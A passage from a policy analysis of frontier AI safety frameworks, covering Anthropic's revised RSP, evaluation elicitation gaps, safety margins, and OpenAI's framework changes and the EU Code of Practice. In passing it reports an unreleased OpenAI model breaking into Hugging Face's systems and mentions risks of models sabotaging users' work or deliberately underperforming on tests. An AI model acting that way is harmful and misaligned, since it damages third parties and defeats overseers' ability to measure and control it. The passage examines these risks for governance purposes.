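| Margin | 6× buffer | Show that the model is far enough from the threshold, with informal forecasts | No set size |

Anthropic lengthened the interval after finding that testing every three months pushed its teams to run evaluations frequently instead of thoroughly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, when it could have promised an assessment at least every six months.

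Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the 2023 policy and publishes the findings on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques such as written reasoning or keeping the best of several answers, more than two years after Wei and colleagues had shown how much written reasoning could improve performance. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the 6× buffer. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

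In the LessWrong discussion, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy gave a different account, saying that the under-elicitation was significant but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation probably would not have taken them across. On this account, the models were safe to release because of that distance rather than the quality of the tests. Relying on such a margin is reasonable as long as it is large and the company is open about doing so.

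That distance has since shrunk. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, instead of relying only on the claim that the model was not capable enough.

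Anthropic rewrote the policy that month and has revised it several times since. For most of the dangers the policy covers, the standard is now whether a developer can make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. For biological weapons, that argument relies mainly on safeguards and on protecting the model weights. For sabotage by AI systems, it may at first rely heavily on what the models cannot do, so an upper bound on capabilities still matters there.

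The Risk Reports must cover every publicly available model, including those released earlier, and describe the evidence about their abilities. This gives Anthropic a regular occasion to reconsider old results. The policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic must rerun its tests on older models with the latest scaffolds, which Clymer's argument would require.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The current policy recommends the strictest measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors also have strong safety measures.

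### OpenAI's revision and the legal rules

Events in 2026 exposed a limit of the pre-release tests that OpenAI's 2025 framework promises. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking, and an incident in which another of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

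A test just before release would have come too late to prevent that break-in. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that training a powerful model and using it internally could be dangerous in themselves. To guard against that danger, a developer would need some idea of a model's limits before finishing the model, when it knows least about them.

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. In 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should minimise the risk of under-elicitation, match the methods that realistic attackers would use, and guard against models that deliberately underperform. They should also monitor models after release and set safety margins that allow for imperfect tests and later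 improvements. The code sets no fixed size for the margin, so each company must decide how much later improvement to allow for.

OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to apply its approach to specific regulatory obligations. It covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.
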